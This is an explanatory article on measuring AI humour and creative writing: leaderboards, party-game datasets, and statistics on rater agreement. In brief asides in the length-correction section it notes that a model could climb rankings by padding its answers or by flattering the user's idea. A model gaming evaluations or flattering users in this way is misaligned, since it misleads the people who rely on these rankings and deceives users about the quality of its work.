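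Careless voting also pushes ratings closer together. Suppose careful voters prefer one system's jokes 70% of the time, but 40% of all voters click at random. The system's win rate falls to 62%, and its rating lead falls from 147 points to 85. A narrow spread can mean that the jokes are about equally good, that people disagree about them, or that some voters weren't reading carefully, and the ratings alone can't show which.

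A judge with more consistent preferences can produce a much wider spread of ratings. *HumorGen* (2026), a study of training small models to write jokes, used 50 of the MWAHAHA headlines and had Llama 3.3-70B choose between jokes from 15 systems. GPT-5 won 605 of its 699 comparisons and was rated 1379, while a small model tuned for humour was rated 791. The set of systems was different and included some weak ones, so the wider spread doesn't show that the human voters were careless.

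### Arena's creative-writing leaderboard

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, has far more votes. A user types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena puts some requests into a creative-writing category, which has its own leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, the page listed 425 models and 1,508,322 votes (Arena, 2026).

| Rank | Model | Rating | Win chance of the leader against it |
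|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,525 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,521 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,518 | 51.0% |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,518 | 51.0% |
| 10 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,490 | 55.0% |
| 15 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,482 | 56.2% |

The words in brackets are settings for how much work the model does before it answers. The top model leads the second by 4 points, so voters would prefer its answer about 506 times in 1,000. Shrinking the margin of error to the size of that lead would take about 29,000 direct votes between the two. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 7,100, and its rating would be uncertain by about 8 points either way. Someone choosing a model to write stories could reasonably ignore the order of the top four and look at the price. The leader's median cost was 24 cents per task, and the runner-up's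 was 3 cents.

Larger gaps do mean something. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,266, would lose to the leader about 82% of the time.

Arena's voters write their own prompts, so the tasks are things people wanted done, and each voter is a good judge of whether the answer was useful. But there is no fixed set of tasks, and the mix changes. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These chats contain longer and harder requests and more coding, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena also found that the votes from these chats favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had been answering, so it added a correction for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula.

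The leaderboard includes no human authors. Its ratings can show that one model's stories are more popular than another's, but a good short-story writer could score far above or far below a model with 1,525 points. To find out, someone would have to enter the writer's stories under the same conditions, which would be difficult because most writers don't answer strangers' requests in a few seconds.

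### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Voters also tended to prefer answers that had more formatting or took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate the wait with more thorough work.

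This doesn't prove that length itself wins votes, because a longer answer may also contain more of what the user wanted. But if it does, a model can rise on the leaderboard by padding its answers.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe Arena's correction, called *style control*. They add terms for style to the difference in strength:

θ(A) − θ(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

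The computer estimates both the strengths and γ, the effect of length, from the votes. It can separate the two because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, γ goes up. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes a 20-token gap count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

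For example, if γ is 1 and two equally strong models write stories of 900 and 600 words, the length term is 300 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2, so the longer story should win about 55% of the time. The corrected leaderboard leaves this advantage out. Its ratings are estimates of how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

When Li and colleagues first corrected for length and formatting, length mattered much more. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

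Discounting length and formatting makes sense for a factual question, where the substance is the answer. In a story, though, style is much of what the reader is judging. A model that writes a long scene because the scene needs the length may lose some of the credit it deserves, because the formula can't distinguish necessary length from padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that, because their analysis is observational, anything that makes an answer both longer and better will distort the estimate.

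The correction also assumes that length affects votes in the same way for every kind of writing. An extra hundred words might improve a ghost story but would ruin a limerick, and the correction applies a single γ to both. In August 2025 Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default again for its search leaderboard, because style seemed to affect votes differently there than in ordinary chat. There is at least as good a reason to suspect a difference in fiction.

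The correction removes only the effects of features that somebody has measured. It has no term for sentimental endings, piled-up metaphors or flattery of the user's idea, so a developer who trained a model to produce them would keep any votes those features won. For short forms, a simpler way to deal with length is to limit it, as MWAHAHA did with its 20-word captions.

### How two votes can change the leader

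Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes somebody would have to delete to change the top of a leaderboard. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, the answer was two, or about 0.003%. Without them, GPT-4-1106-preview overtook GPT-4-0125-preview and took first place. (These are two versions of GPT-4, so the data are old.)

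In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on the fit. If a model has a 95% chance of winning and wins, its rating hardly changes, but a loss lowers it a lot.

To find such votes, Huang and colleagues estimate how much the gap between two models would change without each vote, delete the most influential votes and refit the ranking model to the rest. Refitting confirms any change of leader they report, but the method can miss an even smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

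The result is less serious than it sounds. Suppose A beats B by 5,001 votes to 4,999. Deleting three of A's wins puts B ahead. With 10,000 votes, the confidence interval for the gap is about 7 points either way, which is narrow for a leaderboard spanning hundreds of points but much wider than A's lead of less than a tenth of a point. The interval therefore already shows that the two are tied. The two GPT-4 versions were in a similar position. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials, each deleting a random 1% of the votes, and the leader kept its place in only 77 of them.

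A lead can depend on a small share of the votes even when the confidence interval supports it. Suppose A wins 5,150 of 10,000 votes. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from 50.5% to 52.5%, so A is clearly ahead. Deleting 301 votes at random would leave A at about 51.5%, because it would remove wins and losses in nearly equal numbers, but deleting 301 of A's wins would put B ahead by one vote. The bootstrap measures how much the result varies when votes are picked by chance, whereas Huang and colleagues measure how it changes when the deleted votes all come from one side.

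The second kind of change looks more dramatic when there are more votes. With 10,000 votes between two models, deleting about 2% of the votes, all wins for the leader, erases a lead that is just large enough to be statistically significant. With a million votes, deleting 0.2% is enough. The evidence for the lead is equally strong in both cases, but a smaller lead can be statistically significant in a larger sample, and erasing a smaller lead means deleting a smaller share of the votes.

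Huang and colleagues also tested ranks based on confidence intervals. Deleting 29 of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.05%, changed which models shared first place. Basketball rankings were also fragile, and deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert raters, was much more robust, and changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain this. Having only six models probably helped too, because a leaderboard with more models is more likely to have two nearly tied at the top.

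Deleting the surprising votes would be a poor remedy. GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, rated both of the decisive votes as atypical of user preferences. An atypical vote may well be a mistake when the question is factual, but a vote on a story or joke may come from someone who simply preferred the other one.

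## What do party games show about human and machine taste?

Arena's voters write their own prompts, so two voters rarely judge the same thing, whereas a party game fixes the options in advance. In Cards Against Humanity, a prompt card has a blank, as in "TSA guidelines now prohibit ___ on airplanes", which players fill with cards from their hands, such as "Goblins" or "The right amount of cocaine". One player, the Card Czar, picks the winner. In a one-person version on the game's website, the player sees a prompt and picks the funniest of ten punchline cards.

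Each of these rounds is a small preference test that researchers don't have to pay for, because people play for fun and the website logs their choices. A model can then choose from the same ten cards. Players may not always concentrate, so Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, dropped rounds that players had skipped, finished in under 10 seconds or left open for more than 120. This left 107,562 of the original 148,497 rounds.

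*Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) uses a log of 298,955 online games of Cards Against Humanity, with 581 prompts and 2,128 punchlines. The players like the game enough to play it alone online, so they are not a controlled sample. A less obvious problem is that almost no round was judged more than once. The average punchline appeared 1,149 times, enough to estimate a win rate near 10% to within two percentage points. But each joke, a particular punchline paired with a particular prompt, appeared only about three times. Of the jokes that anybody picked, 77% won just once. The caption contest has more data on each joke, with an average of 129 ratings per caption.

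### Which cards win

Ofer and Shahaf trained several programs to predict which card a player would pick. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A rule that ignored the prompt and chose the card with the best past win rate was right 20.7% of the time, and most of the more elaborate programs did slightly worse. The one that did better, at 21.1%, also used each card's position on the screen. Players tended to pick cards near the centre.

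Short, crude cards did best. "Syphilis" won often, while "Being seen reading Infinite Jest" and "Three elves at a time", which the novelist Neil Gaiman wrote, almost never did. Cards with fewer than five words had a 9% higher win rate, perhaps because a short phrase fits more prompts.

We can't conclude from the log that players barely read the prompt, because three showings per joke give a program little chance to learn which combinations work. Some combinations clearly do work. For example, "Dying" won much more often than usual as the answer to "What makes life worth living?" Ofer and Shahaf also tested a program given only the prompt, which scored 9.9%. It could only guess, because all ten cards in a round share the same prompt.

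Much of the programs' success came from memorizing individual cards. When Ofer and Shahaf tested one of the best programs on punchlines missing from its training data, it picked the winner only 14.6% of the time.

### Five models play the same rounds

Fettach and colleagues gave 4,947 rounds from 2023–25 to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They told each model that profanity was fine and asked it to pick the funniest card. Every model played every round twice, with the cards in a new random order each time. Of the 9,894 records, 9,612 had a valid answer from all five models. Gemini caused nearly all the failures, probably because the cards triggered its content filter.

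| Comparison | How often the picks match |
|---|---|
| Random card and player | 10% |
| Model and player | 13–18% |
| Most popular card and player | 19.11% |
| Program trained on players' picks and player | 19.77% |
| Two different models | 21.4–44.9% |
| A model and itself, after reshuffling | 49.5–63.3% |

Claude matched the players most often, followed by Grok and Gemini, with DeepSeek and GPT behind. Match rates didn't seem to vary much by players' gender, race or politics, but Fettach and colleagues could identify only 824 players, too few to detect small differences.

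All five models had position biases. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list, Grok favoured the last, and Claude mildly favoured early ones. The models also differed from the players in the topics they chose. Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok chose cards about bodily functions and gross-out humour in 31–40% of their picks, compared with 21% for the players, and sexual cards in 29–38%, compared with 24%. GPT picked sexual cards only 15% of the time and chose miscellaneous objects instead. All five picked cards about politics and society (6–8%, against 14%) and about identity (3–5%, against 10%) less often than the players did.

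To test how far these habits explained each model's picks, Fettach and colleagues fitted a formula that used only the cards' topics and positions, not the prompt. It predicted Grok's pick 36% of the time, DeepSeek's 35%, Gemini's 34%, Claude's 24% and GPT's 17%, so Claude and GPT were choosing mostly on some other basis.

### What a match rate of 18% means

Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models share a sense of humour that differs from people's. But each round records only one person's pick, and people may disagree a great deal, so a match rate of 13–18% may be weaker evidence for this than it seems.

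Suppose 100 people saw the same ten cards. Twenty picked the favourite, and the other 80 split almost evenly among the remaining nine. A judge who knew the crowd's taste perfectly would always choose the favourite and would match a given player 20% of the time. Two players drawn at random would match only 11% of the time. A model that matched players 15% of the time here would agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

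Agreement among models could also be misleading. Two models that always picked the crowd's favourite would agree with each other in every round, but each would match individual players' picks only 20% of the time. So models can agree with one another far more than with individual people, even when they understand people's taste perfectly.

The popularity baseline rules out this explanation. Always choosing the most popular card matched players 19.11% of the time, so the best achievable score is at least that high. All five models scored lower, so they can't have shared a perfect knowledge of the crowd's favourites. Fettach and colleagues write of an "accuracy ceiling", but their data give only a lower limit for the best possible score, which could be 21% or 60%. The website could estimate the ceiling by dealing the same ten cards to a few hundred people.

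The baseline had a large advantage because it used data from 84,110 other rounds on how the same cards had fared with the same kind of player, while the models got no examples. Ofer and Shahaf's program may be a fairer comparison. It scored 14.6% on unfamiliar cards, which is within the models' range, although it was tested on different rounds from an earlier log.

The topics are stronger evidence of a real difference in taste. Disagreement among people would make a model with the crowd's average taste miss many individual picks, but it wouldn't make the model choose gross-out cards nearly twice as often as the crowd does. Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training steers models away from political and identity jokes. The instructions may have contributed too, because they allowed profanity, and a model could reasonably take that as a hint that the rude card is the right answer.

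Position bias can't explain why the models agree, because Fettach and colleagues compared one model's first run with another's second run, when the cards were in a different order. Two models that both tended to pick the third slot would usually have picked different cards. Position bias therefore probably lowers the agreement between models, and it also lowers their match with players. Running each round through many shuffles and taking the most frequent pick would remove most of the bias.

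Having a taste is also different from predicting someone else's. In the ordinary card game, a good player submits the card the current Czar will like. Fettach and colleagues asked the models what they found funniest, but scored their answers as predictions of a stranger's taste.

Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, tested the second skill without human players. Claude Opus 4.5 had to pick which of two cards GPT-4o preferred, in 147 hands where the two models consistently disagreed. Because the hands were chosen for that disagreement, Claude was right only 0.7% of the time when it followed its own taste. Telling Claude to guess the judge's preference raised this to 19.0%, and naming the judge raised it to 25.9%. Claude reached 72.8% when it saw 97 of GPT-4o's past choices, and 82.3% when it also saw GPT-4o's reasons.

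This is less impressive than it looks, because the 97 examples also came from hands on which the two models disagreed. Claude could have scored about 99% by working out its own choice and picking the other card, without learning anything else about GPT-4o's humour. Still, the models in Fettach and colleagues' experiment might well have done better after seeing a few hundred of the players' picks.

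### Games in which players write the jokes

Card games test only how well players choose answers, but in the Japanese comedy game Oogiri, players also write them. One prompt was "Tear a coupon to pieces and say one line." A popular human answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1 wrote "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?"

Several websites run Oogiri contests, but they differ in whether voters can see how many votes each answer already has. Bokete shows the counts, so an answer that gets a few early votes may attract more because it looks popular. Oogiri-Chaya and Oogiri Sogo hide them until voting ends. According to *A Causality-aware Paradigm for Evaluating Creativity of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Bokete is a main source for Oogiri-GO, a dataset of over 130,000 entries in three languages, and 78% of the entries come with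 a count of likes.

In *Oogiri-Master*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 908 Oogiri Sogo prompts, with about 96 answers and 172 votes per prompt. Voters couldn't see the counts, which deals with the bandwagon problem, but each answer got only about 1.8 votes on average. They treat answers with no votes as unfunny. If all 96 answers were equally funny and the votes fell at random, about 16 would still get none, so some of the "unfunny" answers may have been good. The luckiest answer would get about six votes. The actual leaders averaged 10.3, so they were probably funnier than most.

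In the benchmark, a model picks the popular answer from two, three or four options, or judges whether a single answer is funny. Random guessing would average about 42% across the tasks. Claude Opus 4 scored 68.7% and GPT-5 67.6%, and GPT-5 rose to 70.7% with hints about what tends to win. The majority vote of 21 crowd workers also scored 68.7%, but on single answers the workers were right only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Murakami and colleagues suggest that the workers' taste may differ from that of the comedy site's users. If so, the models have matched outsiders at predicting what those users enjoy, which is a narrower achievement than understanding humour as well as people do.

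Shorter answers may do better in party games. The most popular Oogiri answers averaged 14 characters, while those with no votes averaged 16. Shorter answers also did better in Cards Against Humanity, whereas voters on chat leaderboards tend to prefer longer ones.

Models did much worse in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025), where they had to write and score answers. For 200 prompts, four Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 (not funny at all) to 4 (extremely funny).

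| Answer | Average funniness, rated by people |
|---|---|
| Human, most votes on the website | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 |
| Popular answer to a different prompt | 0.68 |

Each model wrote one answer per prompt, while the top human answer ranked above at least nine others and often more than a hundred. It is therefore fairer to compare the models with the middle human answer, which Gemini came close to matching.

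The same models were poor judges. People rated the answers from the wrong prompts lowest of all, but Gemini gave them an average of 3.29, almost as high as the best human answers. The correlation between a model's funniness scores and people's was between 0.17 and 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The answers people found funny were mostly the ones they found relatable. The models' scores followed novelty more closely, which may be why answers unrelated to the prompt did so well.

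These results may differ from Murakami and colleagues' partly because the tasks differ. A model that gives nearly everything a 3 can still pick the better of two answers when given both together. The choice of models probably matters too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in both studies, scored 53.4% on Murakami and colleagues' benchmark, well below Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

### Points for honesty and points for agreement

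Players respond to how a game awards points. Two games about news headlines show how much this can change what the votes mean.

In Unfun.me, players edit a satirical headline until it looks like real news, because removing a joke is much easier than writing one. West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire*, give the example "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder", which becomes serious if "Bob Dylan" replaces "God". Other players then say how likely they think it is that the headline is real. The editor's reward is

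√(average belief that it is real × similarity to the original)

Similarity is 1 minus the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer headline. Turning "God" into "Bob Dylan" takes two changes, and the new headline has six words, so the similarity is 0.67. If players think the new headline is 80% likely to be real, the reward is √(0.8 × 0.67) = 0.73. A player earns close to zero by changing nothing, which keeps the joke, or by writing an unrelated headline.

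The judges also need a reason to be honest, but nobody can mark their answer for an edited headline right or wrong. So the game also shows each judge a second headline, which is either real news or real satire, and the judge doesn't know which of the two headlines will count. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. For a judge who is 70% sure that the second headline is real news, the table compares this rule with a simpler one that awards the probability itself.

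| Judge's answer | Expected reward, simple rule | Expected reward, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −1.39 |

Under the simple rule, it pays to exaggerate. With the logarithm, the best answer is what the judge actually believes.

The edits also show which words make a headline funny. Players produced 2,801 edited headlines, and among the successful ones that changed a single phrase, 89% changed a noun phrase, usually near the end. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) later used about 11,000 edits to compare language models with human players. Sakabe and colleagues summarise its result by saying that models are good at removing humour but much worse at adding it.

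In FunLines, players change one word of a real headline to make it funny, such as replacing "donors" with "hair" to get "Sanders says he has more hair than Trump". Other players rate the result from 0 to 3. A funniness rating has no true answer to check it against, so the game gives raters points for being close to other players' ratings and takes points away for large differences (Hossain, Krumm and colleagues, 2020, *Stimulating Creativity with FunLines*). This discourages players from marking rivals down, but someone who finds a headline hilarious and expects everyone else to rate it 1 has an incentive to rate it 1 too.

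Raters in FunLines agreed slightly more than the paid workers in an earlier project by the same team (0.25 against 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their ratings moved closer to the average as they played. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign of better data. The data may be better for predicting what most players will like, but the game rewarded people for agreeing and told them when they hadn't, so its ratings would be a poor measure of how much tastes differ.

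The rules also limit which jokes can win. FunLines blocked slang, crude sexual references and bathroom jokes, which do well in Cards Against Humanity.

FunLines had a budget of $1,000, with $560 for prizes and $440 to pay 100 workers to get the game started. Each fully rated headline cost 12 cents, compared with 30 cents in the earlier project. The average rating was also higher, at 1.26 compared with 0.94, but the two projects used different raters, and FunLines players could skip any headline they couldn't make funny.

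### A caption game between people and machines

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues proposed a game in which AI-written captions would compete with human ones. It is unclear whether they built it.

Such a game would test captions directly, which is useful because skill at one kind of humour only partly carries over to another. In a paper listed in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf trained models on up to three kinds of humour and tested them on a new one. The highest accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 75%.

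A caption game could also fill a gap in the Cards Against Humanity logs by showing the same pair of captions to hundreds of players. Their votes would show how often people agree with one another, which limits how well a model could do. The designers would have to hide who wrote each caption and choose either contest winners or ordinary entries for the human side. They would also have to award points carefully. If players earned points for helping the humans win, many would vote for whichever caption they thought a person had written, and the game would measure how well they could spot a machine.

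## How far do raters agree, and what does averaging fix?

One person's opinion of a caption is a poor guide to what the contest's voters thought of it. Zhang and colleagues showed paid workers a cartoon with two captions, one from the crowd's top ten and one ranked between 1000 and 1009, and asked which was funnier. The workers chose the top-ten caption 60.79% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. The test used only 200 pairs, so the true rate could be from about 54% to 68%.

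The workers weren't necessarily wrong the other 39% of the time, because their choices were scored against the taste of visitors to the magazine's website. Some workers probably clicked carelessly, some had unusual taste, and paid workers may like different captions from people who read *The New Yorker*. Mankoff, who worked on the study, remarks that jokes would never fall flat if people could always predict what others find funny.

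### Experts, on pairs and on groups

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, gave a similar test to five well-known figures from the caption contest world, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. Each expert judged two pairs of captions for each of 50 cartoons.

| Judge | Captions compared | Agreement with the crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One paid worker | Ranks 1–10 and 1000–1009 | 60.8% |
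| One expert, on average | Ranks 1 and 1000 | 78% |
| Majority of the five experts | Ranks 1 and 1000 | 84% |
| One expert, on average | Ranks 30 and 300 | 61.6% |
| Majority of the five experts | Ranks 30 and 300 | 66% |

The experts did much better than the workers, although their pairs were slightly easier because the better caption was always the crowd's number one. When the captions were ranked 30th and 300th, the experts did only about as well as the workers had on far more unequal pairs. In a contest with 6,000 entries, both of those captions are in the top 5%, so the crowd liked them both.

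Mankoff was the best of the five, at about 85% on the easier pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor scored 94.28% on a different task. He chose the funnier of two groups of captions, ten from the top of the ranking and ten from around rank 1000. The fair comparison is with paid workers, who scored only 57–59% on the same kind of groups.

The workers did no better with groups, which is odd because a larger sample of captions should make the choice easier. Suppose a worker's reaction to each caption is the crowd's opinion plus random noise, with enough noise to make the worker right 61% of the time when comparing single captions. By averaging ten reactions on each side, the same worker would be right about 81% of the time. Perhaps the workers didn't read all twenty captions carefully, or one very good or very bad caption determined their choice.

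### What a majority can fix

If random noise were the only problem, more votes would solve it, because careless clicks would cancel out and leave the slight lean towards the better caption. Suppose each vote independently has a 61% chance of matching the crowd ranking. The majority vote among 25 people would then match it about 87% of the time, and among 101 people about 99%.

Averaging workers' votes only works if most workers agree with the contest's crowd on every pair. Suppose that on 70% of the pairs, three-quarters of workers prefer the crowd's choice, but on the other 30% only 28% do, because their taste is different. A single worker still agrees with the crowd on about 61% of all pairs.

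| Votes on each pair | 61% chance on every pair | Workers' taste differs on some pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 5 | 70% | 67% |
| 25 | 87% | 70% |
| 101 | 99% | 70% |

When tastes differ, a bigger panel measures the workers' preferences more reliably, but the score never gets above 70%. The workers' 60.79% is compatible with either column. To tell which column is closer to the truth, researchers would need many workers to judge the same pairs.

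The experts' votes were not independent in this sense. Five independent judges who were each right 78% of the time would reach a correct majority about 93% of the time, but the experts did so only 84% of the time. With only 50 pairs, that gap could be partly chance. But any two experts also agreed with each other 77% of the time, when independent errors would have produced only 66%. The experts may share a taste that differs from the voters', or some pairs may have been easy to judge and others hard. Either way, five experts provide less information than five independent judges. Bandwagon voting on sites like Bokete has the same effect.

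### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both find most captions unfunny will agree most of the time by chance alone. If each picked 20 of the same 100 captions as funny at random, they would agree on 68 captions on average, 4 that both called funny and 64 that both called unfunny.

| | Second rater: funny | Second rater: unfunny |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: funny | 8 | 12 |
| First rater: unfunny | 12 | 68 |

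They agree on 76 captions, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked 20 captions at random, they would have agreed on about 68, made up of 4 that both called funny and 64 that both called unfunny. *Kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance but is calculated from disagreement, so it can count a 1 against a 5 as worse than a 1 against a 2. It also works when some ratings are missing.

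How far raters agree depends on the question they are asked, as values from several studies show. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, had 20 people rate each of 10,000 short texts for a shared task called HaHackathon. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers trained on creative writing programmes (MFAs) and college-educated general readers to choose between literary excerpts by people and by AI. For comparison, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an agreement value for a general preference task that isn't about creative work.

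| Study | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Meaney and colleagues | Is this text meant to be funny? | alpha 0.74 |
| Meaney and colleagues | How offensive is it? | alpha 0.52 |
| Meaney and colleagues | How funny is it? | alpha 0.12 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Rank 1 or rank 1000? (experts) | kappa 0.36 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Rank 30 or rank 300? (experts) | kappa 0.23 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Which is better written? (MFA readers) | kappa 0.41 |
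| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Which is better written? (general readers) | kappa 0.08 |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | Which response is better? | alpha 0.25 |

People largely agree on whether something is a joke but hardly agree on how funny it is. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Meaney and colleagues discarded the work of raters who failed to recognise enough obvious jokes. Still, an alpha of 0.12 for funniness is very low, even compared with the 0.25 for general preferences.

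These numbers are hard to compare across studies because kappa depends on how the analyst defines the categories. Two of Zhou and colleagues' experts agreed on 77% of the easier pairs. If the categories were "left caption" and "right caption", each chosen half the time, kappa would be about 0.55. The published kappa of 0.36 implies a chance agreement of 64%, probably because the categories were "higher-ranked" and "lower-ranked". The experts usually chose the higher-ranked caption, so the formula attributed much of their agreement to chance, even though a shared preference for good captions is the kind of agreement one would hope to find.

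Raters can also have a low kappa and still produce a clear overall result. Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers chose the AI excerpt about 57% of the time, a preference far too consistent across 516 readers to be luck. If every reader had a 57% chance of choosing the AI excerpt in every pair, any two readers would agree only 51% of the time and kappa would be about zero, but the win rate would come out near 57% with each new set of readers. Kappa measures how well one reader's choices predict another's, not whether the overall result will repeat.

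### From weak agreement to a stable average

A standard formula, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, connects the agreement between individuals to the reliability of their average. If two raters' scores have a correlation of *r*, then

reliability of the average of *n* raters = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

This is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of *n* raters. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of how people rate the beauty of pictures, two people's ratings correlated at only 0.40 on average. But when the researchers split the ratings at random into two halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.976. By the formula, about 60 raters per picture in each half would be enough to produce that correlation.

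Jokes need more raters. *Humor creation during efforts to find humorous cognitive reappraisals of threatening situations* used eight raters, a large panel, because people differ so much in what they find funny. Their ratings of 477 humorous ideas had a reliability of 0.73. If that figure is for the average of the eight, the correlation between two raters was about 0.25. HaHackathon's alpha of 0.12 can be treated roughly as a correlation. On that basis, the average of its 20 ratings has a reliability of about 0.74, and reaching 0.9 would take over 60 raters.

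800 ratings of a caption can produce a very stable average even if any two raters barely agree. But the formula assumes that the next panel of raters comes from the same population.

### A majority of whom?

Suppose that group A prefers caption X to caption Y 80% of the time, and group B prefers it only 20% of the time.

| Group A's share of the panel | Votes for X |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
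| 40% | 44% |

With 10,000 votes, each of these percentages is accurate to about one point either way. Two researchers with different panels could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether X or Y is funnier, both with great confidence. A third, with a panel split evenly between the two groups, would report that the captions are equally good, although almost nobody in either group thinks so. More votes make each result more precise, but it still describes only that panel's mix of people.

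Something like this happened with Chakrabarty and colleagues' excerpts. When the AI systems worked only from prompts, MFA readers chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and general readers chose it 57% of the time. (The published odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, divide the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human one does, so they are the squares of the ordinary odds.) At these rates, the human writers would need a panel with more than about a quarter MFA readers to win. The study had 28 MFA readers and 516 general readers, so the AI would have won comfortably if the researchers had counted one vote from each.

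In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that such differences explain much of the conflict between studies of AI fiction. They took five datasets with 101 readers and fitted a separate model to each reader's preferences, using 17 measurable features of the stories. The readers fell into two clusters. One, made up mostly of lay readers, gave more weight to readability and sentence structure. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to variety of themes, rhythm and emotion. But the experts and lay readers came from different datasets and had read different stories, so the stories may account for some of the difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same excerpts.

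### Camps or a continuum?

Researchers have tried to identify taste groups from votes, since real audiences aren't already sorted by taste. *Who Laughs with Whom?* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2026) used the voting histories of 276 active users of an Oogiri website to sort them into seven groups. Some groups had nearly opposite tastes in particular kinds of joke, such as self-deprecating answers and those using internet slang, which some liked and others disliked. Across all the features studied, the preferences of one pair of groups had a correlation of −0.39. Most groups, however, liked wordplay and medium-length answers.

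The seven groups are not very distinct, though, scoring 0.025 on a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means well-separated ones. The sorting method produces as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not there are natural divisions. Murakami and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have put some users together because they had voted on the same prompts. Even so, how human a model's taste looks depends on which group it is compared with. GPT-5.1's preferences correlated at 0.57 with one group's and at −0.22 with those of all the voters together.

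Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, found that people's tastes vary along a continuum rather than falling into distinct groups. He reanalysed ratings of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes by about 20,000 people, and tested how best to predict a new person's ratings from a small sample of their judgements. One model assumed that everybody has the same taste. Another let people differ in how much they cared about each quality, but not in whether they liked or disliked it. A third allowed such reversals, so that one person could like abstract art for the same quality that puts others off.

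For artworks, allowing reversals helped. On the main dimension, from abstract to figurative, 28% of raters were on the opposite side from the population as a whole. Their tastes were one end of a continuous range. Individual differences were much smaller among 129 students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks, so the 28% figure is specific to the first set of raters.

Jokes had the weakest shared preferences of all the material. Allowing reversals hardly improved the predictions, but Higashi warns that the model without reversals can partly imitate them. The small improvement is therefore not enough to conclude that people mostly differ in how much they enjoy various kinds of joke.

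Researchers who balance a panel by age and gender may still get an unusual mix of tastes. *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019) grouped people only by how funny they found single words, and the groups differed in average age and gender. Higashi, however, could barely recover such traits from people's preferences in four datasets of faces and artworks. Both results can be true, because a real difference between group averages may be too small for researchers to infer much about an individual.

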